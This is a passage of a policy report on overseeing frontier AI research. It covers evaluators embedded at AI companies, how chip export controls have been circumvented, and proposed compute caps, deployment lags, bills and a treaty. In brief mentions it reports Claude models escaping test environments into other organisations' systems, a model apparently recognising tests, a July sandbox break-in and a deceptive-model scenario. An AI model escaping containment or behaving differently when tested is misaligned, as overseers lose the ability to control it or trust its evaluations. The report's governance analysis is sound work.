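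An earlier exchange makes some influence more likely. In May METR criticised the February risk report for ignoring the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. The August report did estimate a partial speed-up. METR also expected the company to revise the public version of the February report in response to its review.

The study of research speed that accompanied the November review took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of the company's models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked to test unreleased models itself nor was given the chance. METR said the redactions mean readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish,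 an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. Legislators or a government examiner could read the evidence in confidence, which would keep it from competitors while ensuring that METR was not the only outsider who knew what it contained.

### Whether companies still set their own rules

METR could tell the public that Anthropic was probably near a threshold, but it could not have ordered the company to act. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) thinks this makes embedded evaluators nearly worthless. Bank supervisors have influence because the law places them inside banks, which may face heavy fines. Evaluators without that legal support remind Karpf of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before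 Enron collapsed.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic matched the salary, it would be paying its own inspectors. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

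Amodei replies that a company can change an industry by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When Anthropic hires someone who chose it for a particular safety practice, he asks the new employee to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He still wants Congress to enact five measures, including embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and limits on speed. In a June blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI likewise argued that the government has classified intelligence and other means that no private company can replicate.

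The record since September partly supports Amodei. Anthropic promised embedded evaluators, Altman immediately promised the same, the accord included a milder version, and OpenAI had four groups under contract within about two months, which is faster than any legislature has moved. But the practice became weaker as it spread, from employee-like access at Anthropic to fixed projects at OpenAI and then to an auditor of the company's choosing for everyone else. If competitors copy only the less demanding parts of a practice, a law would have to require the rest.

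Karpf's comparison with Enron is too harsh in one respect, because Arthur Andersen earned large fees from Enron, whereas METR took no money from Anthropic and publicly contradicted it on an important question. The worry about jobs is harder to answer, and OpenAI's cooling-off periods only partly address it. Gyges's point about authority holds for both companies. An evaluator that the company can dismiss has a reason to save its objections for the worst cases, and the public might not learn which lesser problems it had let pass.

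### From changed conduct to lower risk

Companies have published frameworks, delayed models, given evaluators access and revised what they report. Nobody can directly observe whether these changes in conduct have made an existential catastrophe less likely, and waiting to see whether one happens would not help much. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% a year without oversight and 0.5% with it, the chance of getting through ten years safely would be about 90% without oversight and 95% with it. Someone who began with even odds that oversight had halved the risk should be only about 51% confident of it after ten safe years.

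Showing that changes in company conduct reduce risk therefore requires a causal argument. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the argument would have to be that a deceptive model does more damage when millions of customers use it than when it stays inside OpenAI. That is plausible for misuse, but less so for loss of control, which could begin inside the company.

Smaller incidents are common enough to count. Mascellino notes that by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. If the number fell from year to year while companies ran more and stronger agents, that would be some evidence of better control. But stricter reporting duties would probably raise the number at first, even if the models were behaving better. Embedded evaluators could produce a more reliable count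 by applying the same definition every year to the company's internal records, including incidents the company had decided not to report.

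## Enforcement cases: how AI controls have been circumvented

Hardly any laws restrict capability research itself, so no court has tried a company for evading one. But governments do restrict the chips the research needs, and prosecutors have documented how people evade those controls.

People circumvent AI controls in four main ways. They move the activity somewhere the rule does not apply, pass it through an intermediary who looks acceptable, relabel it as something the rule allows, or obtain the result without doing the restricted work. Some of these methods are legal, and officials have known about some of them for years.

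### What the chip controls restrict

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The requirement also applies to Hong Kong, to servers that contain the chips, and to re-exports from other countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. A company in Singapore that bought the chips legally therefore still needs a U.S. licence to send them on to China.

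The Commerce Department scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Under rules from October 2023, a chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence, and so do most AI chips above 2,400. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training frontier models at the time, scores about 15,800.

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, reversing years of policy (The Wire China, 2026). The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory.

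### Moving the work

Export controls apply to the chip rather than the person using it, so a developer in China can rent computing power in another country over the internet without any chip crossing a border. In January 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba agreed to rent computing power remotely from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Washington had historically allowed such deals, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026). At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, the committee's chair, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and called this unacceptable (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Much of this use may have been lawful, though.

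There is no documented case of an AI company moving its research abroad to escape limits on it, as Martin Cline moved his DNA experiments. The move would be easier for an AI company than it was for Cline, because the company could rent computing power abroad while its staff stayed at home.

### Passing chips through an intermediary

Most American prosecutions involve a third party who poses as the final customer. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people who had allegedly used a fake Florida real-estate business as a front to ship hundreds of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). In October 2026 the owner of a California technology company was charged over the alleged smuggling of servers worth more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested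 for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

The March 2026 indictment describes a larger scheme. Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that its staff and the defendants falsified records to present it as the end user. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. None of this has been proved in court. If it is true, inspectors need to check that servers work as well as count them.

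Company checks sometimes stop a sale. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports on another 2026 indictment, over servers that allegedly went through Thailand. Nvidia said the buyers in that case had failed its checks and received no chips from the company. But Nvidia earns money from every sale it approves, and its judgement about its largest customer in Southeast Asia is now in dispute.

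### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began as part of a Chinese gaming company and passed to its current Singaporean owner in November 2023. Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner four days later. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts the number of chips at more than 136,000.

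American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month without being ordered to. On 23 November 2026, 18 months after the request for records, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, several related firms and an Alibaba subsidiary on its trade blacklist. American companies now need a licence to deal with them and would probably not get one. The department already had the legal power to act, and the goods had serial numbers and invoices, but the blacklisting still took almost as long as the 21-month response in the earlier example, which included a wait for a new law.

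On 8 December prosecutors added a defendant to the March case and alleged that the conspirators had diverted servers to China partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The new defendant allegedly used companies he owned to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Megaspeed is not among the three defendants, who are all individuals.

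Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired a US law firm to count its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Tom's Hardware recounts that reporters found its offices almost empty, but a cloud company keeps its chips in data centres and may need few office staff. Bloomberg's evidence is stronger. It found from filings with Chinese regulators that companies linked to Megaspeed and one of its former executives had installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai. It is not known how many of the 136,000 chips, if any, reached China.

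### What Nvidia's chief executive conceded

In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 1 December 2026 he answered questions under oath from two House committees. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. The committee's Republicans described a smaller concession in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). They wrote that Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remarks.

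Huang said in a prepared statement that "to the best of my knowledge" Megaspeed had not diverted chips, according to Gioino (2026), *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*. He added that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. He could not recall what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed.

There is also a dispute about who knew what. Nvidia says the government never sent it the formal letter that would have required a licence for sales to Megaspeed. Scott has ordered the Commerce Department to preserve its records and produce a list of such letters. If officials had suspected the company since 2024 and did not warn its main supplier, they were partly responsible for the failure.

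### Relabelling, and cheating the test

The simplest form of relabelling is to swap the physical labels. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said that workers in an American warehouse had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. One Texas businessman had already pleaded guilty, so the case is stronger evidence than an indictment alone.

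A company can also legally redesign a product to fall just outside a definition. The 2022 rules depended partly on how fast chips exchange data, so Nvidia sold China the H800, an H100 with slower connections. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of Europe's compute threshold. After the 2023 rules covered the H800, Nvidia designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold.

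Volkswagen went further and cheated the test. From 2009 to 2015 it sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly during them. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Official laboratories missed this for years because they ran a known procedure under known conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions while driving the cars on ordinary roads. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults, and admitted the deception only when regulators threatened not to approve its next models. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American penalties.

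Nobody has caught an AI company cheating on an official safety test in this way, or passing off restricted research as something else. The nearest public case is from April 2025, when Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4, tuned for conversation, in a popular chatbot ranking. It came second, but the downloadable version later ranked far lower. Meta broke no law, but a company whose product a regulator might block would have a much stronger incentive to do something similar.

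An AI model might also recognise a test without being told to, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes seemed to. The remedy that worked on Volkswagen would help too, since evaluators can compare a model's test results with records of what it does in everyday use.

### Getting the result without the work

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In February, Anthropic had said that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

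Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks with the United States in July, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

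The number of exchanges does not establish how much distillation contributed. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But distillation can work with far fewer than 16 million examples. It seems safer to treat distillation as one factor among several, because DeepSeek and others have published original methods that American researchers have adopted, and answers from Claude could not have taught a company how to run a large training cluster. If American companies manage to block most distillation, the next year should provide better evidence, and a sharp widening of the gap would support the US official's view.

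Developers can also obtain others' work illegally, through theft. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while he was involved with Chinese firms. Of the four kinds of circumvention, this one has the clearest documented cases in AI research. The copying and the distillation both gave developers some of the benefit of work they had not done, but neither evaded a limit on research.

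### How many chips got through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count successful smuggling directly.

If the allegations in the March indictment are true, the lower estimate looks too low. Megaspeed paid roughly $34,000 per chip, including servers. At that price, the alleged $2.5 billion scheme would have involved about 74,000 chips over two years. Even if most of them moved in 2025, this scheme alone could account for the entire lower estimate.

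The 140,000 smuggled chips may have roughly doubled the computing power for training that China could buy from Nvidia in 2024. Analysts expected Nvidia to sell China about a million H20s that year, so smuggling would have added 14% to the number of legal chips. But an H20 has only about 15% of an H100's speed, so if the smuggled chips were all H100s, they supplied nearly as much raw computing power as the million H20s. This comparison understates the H20's value for running finished models, which depends more on memory. The number smuggled was still far below the roughly 485,000 comparable Nvidia chips that Microsoft alone bought in 2024, according to the research firm Omdia.

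### Whether a leaky control still slows its target

Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have bought a million H100s in 2024 instead of a million H20s. The legal H20s would then give them 15% of the compute they wanted, and smuggled H100s would add to that. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, they make up for the missing compute after 8 × log₂(1/*f*) months, where *f* is the share of the wanted compute that the companies have. The last column uses the faster rate, a sixfold gain each year.

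| Smuggled H100s | Share of uncontrolled compute | Delay, halving every 8 months | Delay, sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22 months | 13 months |
| 10,000 | 16% | 21 months | 12 months |
| 140,000 | 29% | 14 months | 8 months |
| 300,000 | 45% | 9 months | 5 months |

In this example, smuggling at the median estimate shortens the delay by about a third. The true delays are probably shorter, because the calculation omits chips rented abroad, chips made in China and annual growth in supply. Still, a control can hinder its target even when it is partly circumvented. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money had never been one.

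The finished models give less reason for confidence. The best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind the closed frontier, a shorter gap than any delay in the table. Distillation and Chinese progress on algorithms may each explain part of the difference, and the controls encouraged some of that progress by making compute scarce. Chinese companies might have drawn level or moved ahead without the controls, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

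The delay of eight to fourteen months matters for existential risk only if someone uses it. It would be a useful part of the extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research, if the leading companies slowed down to do that research. If they kept racing, the controls would mainly change who was ahead. If they slowed down by more than the time the controls had gained them, they could end up in the situation from the race model, where one unregulated rival undoes a safety floor.

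### From chips to ideas

A smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, but a single leak can make an idea available to everyone. If 1% of chip buyers break the rules, about 99% of the chips stay where they should. If 200 researchers know a secret method and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the probability that they all keep quiet that year is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 20 researchers, it is about 82%. Restricting an idea therefore depends much more on how few people know it than on how well most of them behave.

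Rivals may also discover a method themselves, without smuggling anything that customs could intercept. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024 without publishing the method. Four months later, DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training in detail.

Evidence of violations is also scarcer in research than in chip smuggling. Prosecutors in the chip cases had invoices, shipping records and warehouse footage. The Google engineer left traces because he copied files, but a researcher who changes jobs can simply remember a method, and California law generally lets employees join a competitor the next day. The lack of known cases in AI research is therefore weak evidence that none have occurred, as it was with the Soviet weapons programme.

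The chip cases are useful mainly as a guide to how enforcement fails. Sellers with a commercial interest did much of the checking, officials acted long after they became suspicious, and legal routes such as remote rental may have mattered as much as crime. A limit on research would face all of these problems. Chip controls can also limit the use of an idea that has already leaked, as long as using it takes a large cluster. DeepSeek knew how to build a better model in 2024 but, by its founder's account, didn't have enough chips to do it.

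## Design studies: how limits on research itself could be defined and checked

A law that limited capability research would have to define that research, and someone would have to check that companies complied. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice, and that policymakers will later adopt a flawed version unless someone works out the details now. Several groups published detailed designs in the autumn of 2026. No government or company has tried any of them in full, and the numbers in them are estimates.

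### Where capability research begins and ends

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a legal definition of these activities. Cutting the compute that companies spend on them should slow AI progress substantially. The cut should still slow progress substantially when companies rearrange or rename their work to escape the definition. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on whether a project falls under the definition, even if they disagree about how useful the project is.

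The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, and it would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield want a narrower one because companies could then use their remaining compute for safety research, and because outside access to models spreads power and lets the public learn what the models can do. Their definition leaves out some kinds of work, including narrow safety research and narrow product development. If officials found those two exceptions too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would accept dropping either or both.

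In doubtful cases they prefer to count too much. If officials count a harmless project by mistake, the company loses some compute, but if officials wrongly exempt a kind of capability research, the company can move as much compute into that research as it likes.

A broad definition of capability research could hold back some of the safety research that the delay is meant to allow, because a lot of safety work also makes models more useful. Suppose a team trains a coding agent to stop cheating on its tests. The agent becomes safer, and customers will also pay more for it. If the project counts as capability research, the team has to compete for limited compute with colleagues who are building the next product.

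Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses very little compute as negligible. That is reasonable while progress depends on large experiments. But if Byrnes is right that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could find a much better learning algorithm, the definition would exempt the most dangerous research.

### Auditing a company's compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, turn a definition of this kind into a procedure.

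1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who started it. For research jobs it also keeps the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model it records which model ran and how much text the model processed, and keeps the transcript unless the customer's contract forbids it.
2. **Classification.** The company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. A mixture of AI systems and people then sorts the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities at all counts as capability research, even if it improves safety too. This includes experiments on algorithms, preparing data, training stronger models and running AI agents that help with any of these.
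3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of some randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. **Verification.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

A cap then moves compute from capability research to other uses. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
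|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company keeps all its chips and can use more of them to earn money, which makes the plan easier to accept than a shutdown. Anthropic expects its published compute figures to change if companies coordinate on pacing.

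Publishing a random sample of projects would expose large deceptions better than small ones. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing about 30 projects, each chosen with a probability proportional to the compute it uses. If 10% of the supposedly harmless compute went to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 came from that 10% would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If the share were 2%, the chance would be about 45%. A reader would also have to recognise the project as capability research from the company's own description.

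Dean and Larsen do not think the basic procedure would work against companies that tried hard to evade it. They estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% cap would allow. They also want false reports to have serious consequences. A company could first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in its financial reports, where it could be held liable for misleading investors.

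### Whether a cap would buy a year

In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster. They call the estimate rough, and it depends heavily on when the explosion would otherwise happen and how much having less compute slows research.

A simple calculation shows how much these two assumptions matter. In the example above, a 15% cap would cut the compute for capability research to between a fifth and a quarter of its previous level. Suppose the explosion would otherwise come after 11 months. If the speed of research rises with the square root of its compute, the cap makes research about half as fast and delays the explosion by a year. If speed rises in direct proportion to compute, the delay is about three years. But if the explosion was only three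 and a half months away, the delay would be just one year even with direct proportion.

Both versions assume that the company's total compute stays the same. If the total doubled every year, 15% of it would equal the original 66% after just over two years. Research would then be back to its old scale, though still smaller than it could have been without the cap. The year would be useful only if the companies under the cap led their rivals by at least that much, or if the rule covered those rivals too.

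Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. They want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

A breakthrough would weaken the cap quickly. If a discovery let researchers get the same results with a tenth of the compute, a company could use 15% of its chips to do work that previously required 150% of them, more than twice what it was using before the cap. Officials would have to lower the cap to 1.5% to restore the original limit. Auditors whose estimates can be wrong by 6% of all compute could not tell whether a company was obeying a cap that small.

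### Delaying the use of new models

A government could instead stop companies from using their newest models for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) describe two versions of this rule. Under a lag, a company may only use models that have reached a certain age, or models no more capable than those. Under a freeze, it may not use any model above a set level of capability. They consider compute caps about as good as these rules or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine them, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag helps more in the long term. A lag restrains a company most when AI does a large part of the research.

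It also holds up better against some breakthroughs. The lag would still apply to a new model that cost a tenth as much to train, because the rule depends on the model's age or ability. But it wouldn't limit discoveries that human researchers make with older tools.

Auditors would need compute records even to enforce a lag. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

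Caps and lags would also create an overhang. Larsen and colleagues note that a cap leaves chips that a company can move back to research, and a lag leaves a more capable model in reserve. If the company made or learned of a discovery during the restriction, it could apply it with all of these resources as soon as the restriction ended. Relaxing the limits gradually would reduce the resulting jump in capabilities.

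IFP, a think tank, proposes slowing automated AI research only once it crosses a threshold. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of this research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources from that research to other work, such as serving customers and developing applications. This avoids slowing research before there is a danger, but it depends on someone noticing in time that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic may have passed its own threshold months before it said so.

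California may be the first place to try such limits. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap compute for frontier research and impose a lag before companies could use a new model to automate that research. Both would start on 1 April 2027. The bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. During the lag, a company could still train and test the new model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

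The spending test makes sense for today's industry but would miss a cheap breakthrough outside the large companies. A large company that found a more efficient method would probably stay covered, because it would still be spending billions and already have trained a model above the threshold. A start-up that found the same method on a budget of $50 million would not be covered.

### Three bills in Congress

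*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
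| How the government can block a model | Commerce Secretary can stop its release | It can refuse approval | Commerce Secretary can suspend it |
| Direct limit on pace | Yes | No | No |
| When it takes effect | Emergency orders almost at once, most duties after 18 months | A model needs approval before release | Reporting starts when a developer crosses 10²⁶ operations (July version) |

The SAFE AI Act is the only one that has sponsors from both parties and the only one that deals directly with the speed of research. Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or the resources the company puts into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as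 a power to ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on capabilities, like any capability trigger, would survive a breakthrough better than a compute threshold. But most of the rules would not apply for 18 months, and if efficiency continues to grow sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given capability will fall about fifteenfold in that time. Until then the government would have only the emergency power. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), reserves that power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

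Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system and give a legal basis to what the administration already does informally. But like any pre-release licensing, it would not cover a breakthrough that stayed inside the company.

The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, but in one respect the version its sponsors introduced in July reaches further into companies than MONITOR does. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, explains that the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use, as well as its release, after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An order would last 45 days at first and then 90, and officials could renew it only with a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

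Companies would have to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if it harmed nobody. According to the commentary, this covers every escape from a test environment, so OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in. Suspending the models would have been harder, because it required a risk of harm on about the scale that California's law defines as catastrophic. The regulator also could not demand documents or testimony, so it would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell it.

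That version would have worked poorly if a discovery had cut the compute needed for training, because a new developer that stayed below 10²⁶ operations would have had no duties. The commentary recommends that the sponsors let officials lower the threshold, which the bill only allowed them to raise. Although the emergency power covered every frontier developer, only the largest companies, about five of them, would have had to retain an outside verifier with a duty to warn the government about an imminent danger.

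### Amodei's five principles and Anthropic's draft

The five principles in Amodei's outline are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The first three would give outsiders information about a company, while the last two would restrict its research. The SAFE AI Act contains something close to all five.

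The draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers six weeks before that outline was much weaker. According to Hashim, it would have let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects they would then compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could not have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI.

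To block a model, the department would have to prove its case in a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

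Judges would protect companies from arbitrary government action, a fair concern for Anthropic after June, but hearings take time. If evaluators needed a month to find a dangerous ability, officials two weeks to decide and a court two months to rule, the order would arrive after three and a half months. That would be two weeks too late if open-weight models were three months behind. Congress could let an order take effect immediately and have a court review it within days.

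Hashim says the draft has good rules on companies' security and addresses automated research to some extent. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language on state laws and deal with some of the other problems in later proposals. Amodei's outline may be part of that change, but it sets out principles, which are easier to endorse than a bill.

### A treaty to stop the research

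No American law can bind Moonshot or a Chinese state laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty meant to bind such developers. It was written by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to stop developing superintelligence. The proposal, also known as Plan S, is one of the lasting arrangements that Larsen and Dean hope a year's delay would make possible.

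Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². For further training of an existing model, the ban would start at 10²³ operations. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it at a declared site open to monitoring. Training DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much computation, although people could keep using existing ones.

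The numbers fit together fairly well for today's methods. If each H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10²⁴. But if a discovery cut the compute needed for a frontier model a thousandfold, from 10²⁶ operations to 10²³, a declared site could legally train one under monitoring, and the hidden cluster could do so in six months.

MIRI would therefore restrict research as well. Countries would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for training large models on scattered, unregistered computers. Inspectors cannot count ideas, so they would rely on interviews with researchers, auditors inside some organisations, protection for whistleblowers, and intelligence services. Members could impose sanctions for a violation or, in the extreme case, disable a facility by force.

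This design is the only one that tries to prevent a compute-saving breakthrough rather than respond to one, and it demands by far the most. Carlsmith's worry about frightening surveillance applies to it, as does his warning about concentrated power, since the coalition would decide what the rest of the world may study. A country might also use a false alarm as an excuse for an attack. MIRI thought its treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that new methods could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. At the sixfold rate, developers can now do with 10²⁴ operations what took about six times as many when MIRI wrote.

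### Checking data centres

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) observes that countries' willingness to sign an agreement like this depends partly on whether they can catch each other cheating. Koonin doubts that they could. In the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), advisers are more hopeful about verifying compute. They think inspectors could verify some facts about AI development now or soon, including the amount of compute and how its owner allocates it. Inspectors can measure a chip's speed, memory and connections to other chips.

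*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for inspectors to check what chips were used for, which counting the chips would not reveal. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were working on and store a digital fingerprint of it. The developer would later hand over a record of the training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors would pick short stretches of the run, repeat them on trusted hardware and check that the results matched the fingerprints. A developer who had secretly trained a different model would have to invent a record that produced the same fingerprints, which should be extremely hard.

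Rival governments would not want each other's inspectors to see that record. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, Cankaya therefore looks for equipment that could be added to existing data centres without exposing their secrets. The work is still at an early stage, and Cankaya invites engineers and diplomats to point out mistakes in the draft.

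Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They found that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification methods, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and schemes based on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. But many of the devices did not exist or had not been tested against a determined opponent, and the report covered only activities that use thousands of advanced chips.

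Verification would have to be very accurate to support a strict limit. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, 1% of the chips could perform more than 10²⁵ operations in a year, over ten times the limit in MIRI's treaty. An error of 1% might be acceptable under an agreement that banned only training runs of 10²⁶ operations. After a large gain in efficiency, the same error could hide a dangerous project. Baker and colleagues' methods also might not apply below a few thousand chips.

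### Free speech and secret research

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech would affect these designs differently. A cap on compute restricts what a company does with its machines, so courts would probably treat it much like other industrial regulation, though no court has ruled on one. Disclosure duties are more open to a First Amendment challenge because they force companies to speak. *Congress moves at tech pace* predicts such a challenge to the FRONTIER Act's transparency rules.

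Requiring a licence before release falls in between. A company that sells access to a model is providing a service, but one that publishes a model's weights can argue, as Daniel Bernstein did about encryption code, that it is publishing information. Courts have long required officials who license speech to decide quickly and allow prompt judicial review, so a licensing law would be safer from legal challenge if it set strict deadlines.

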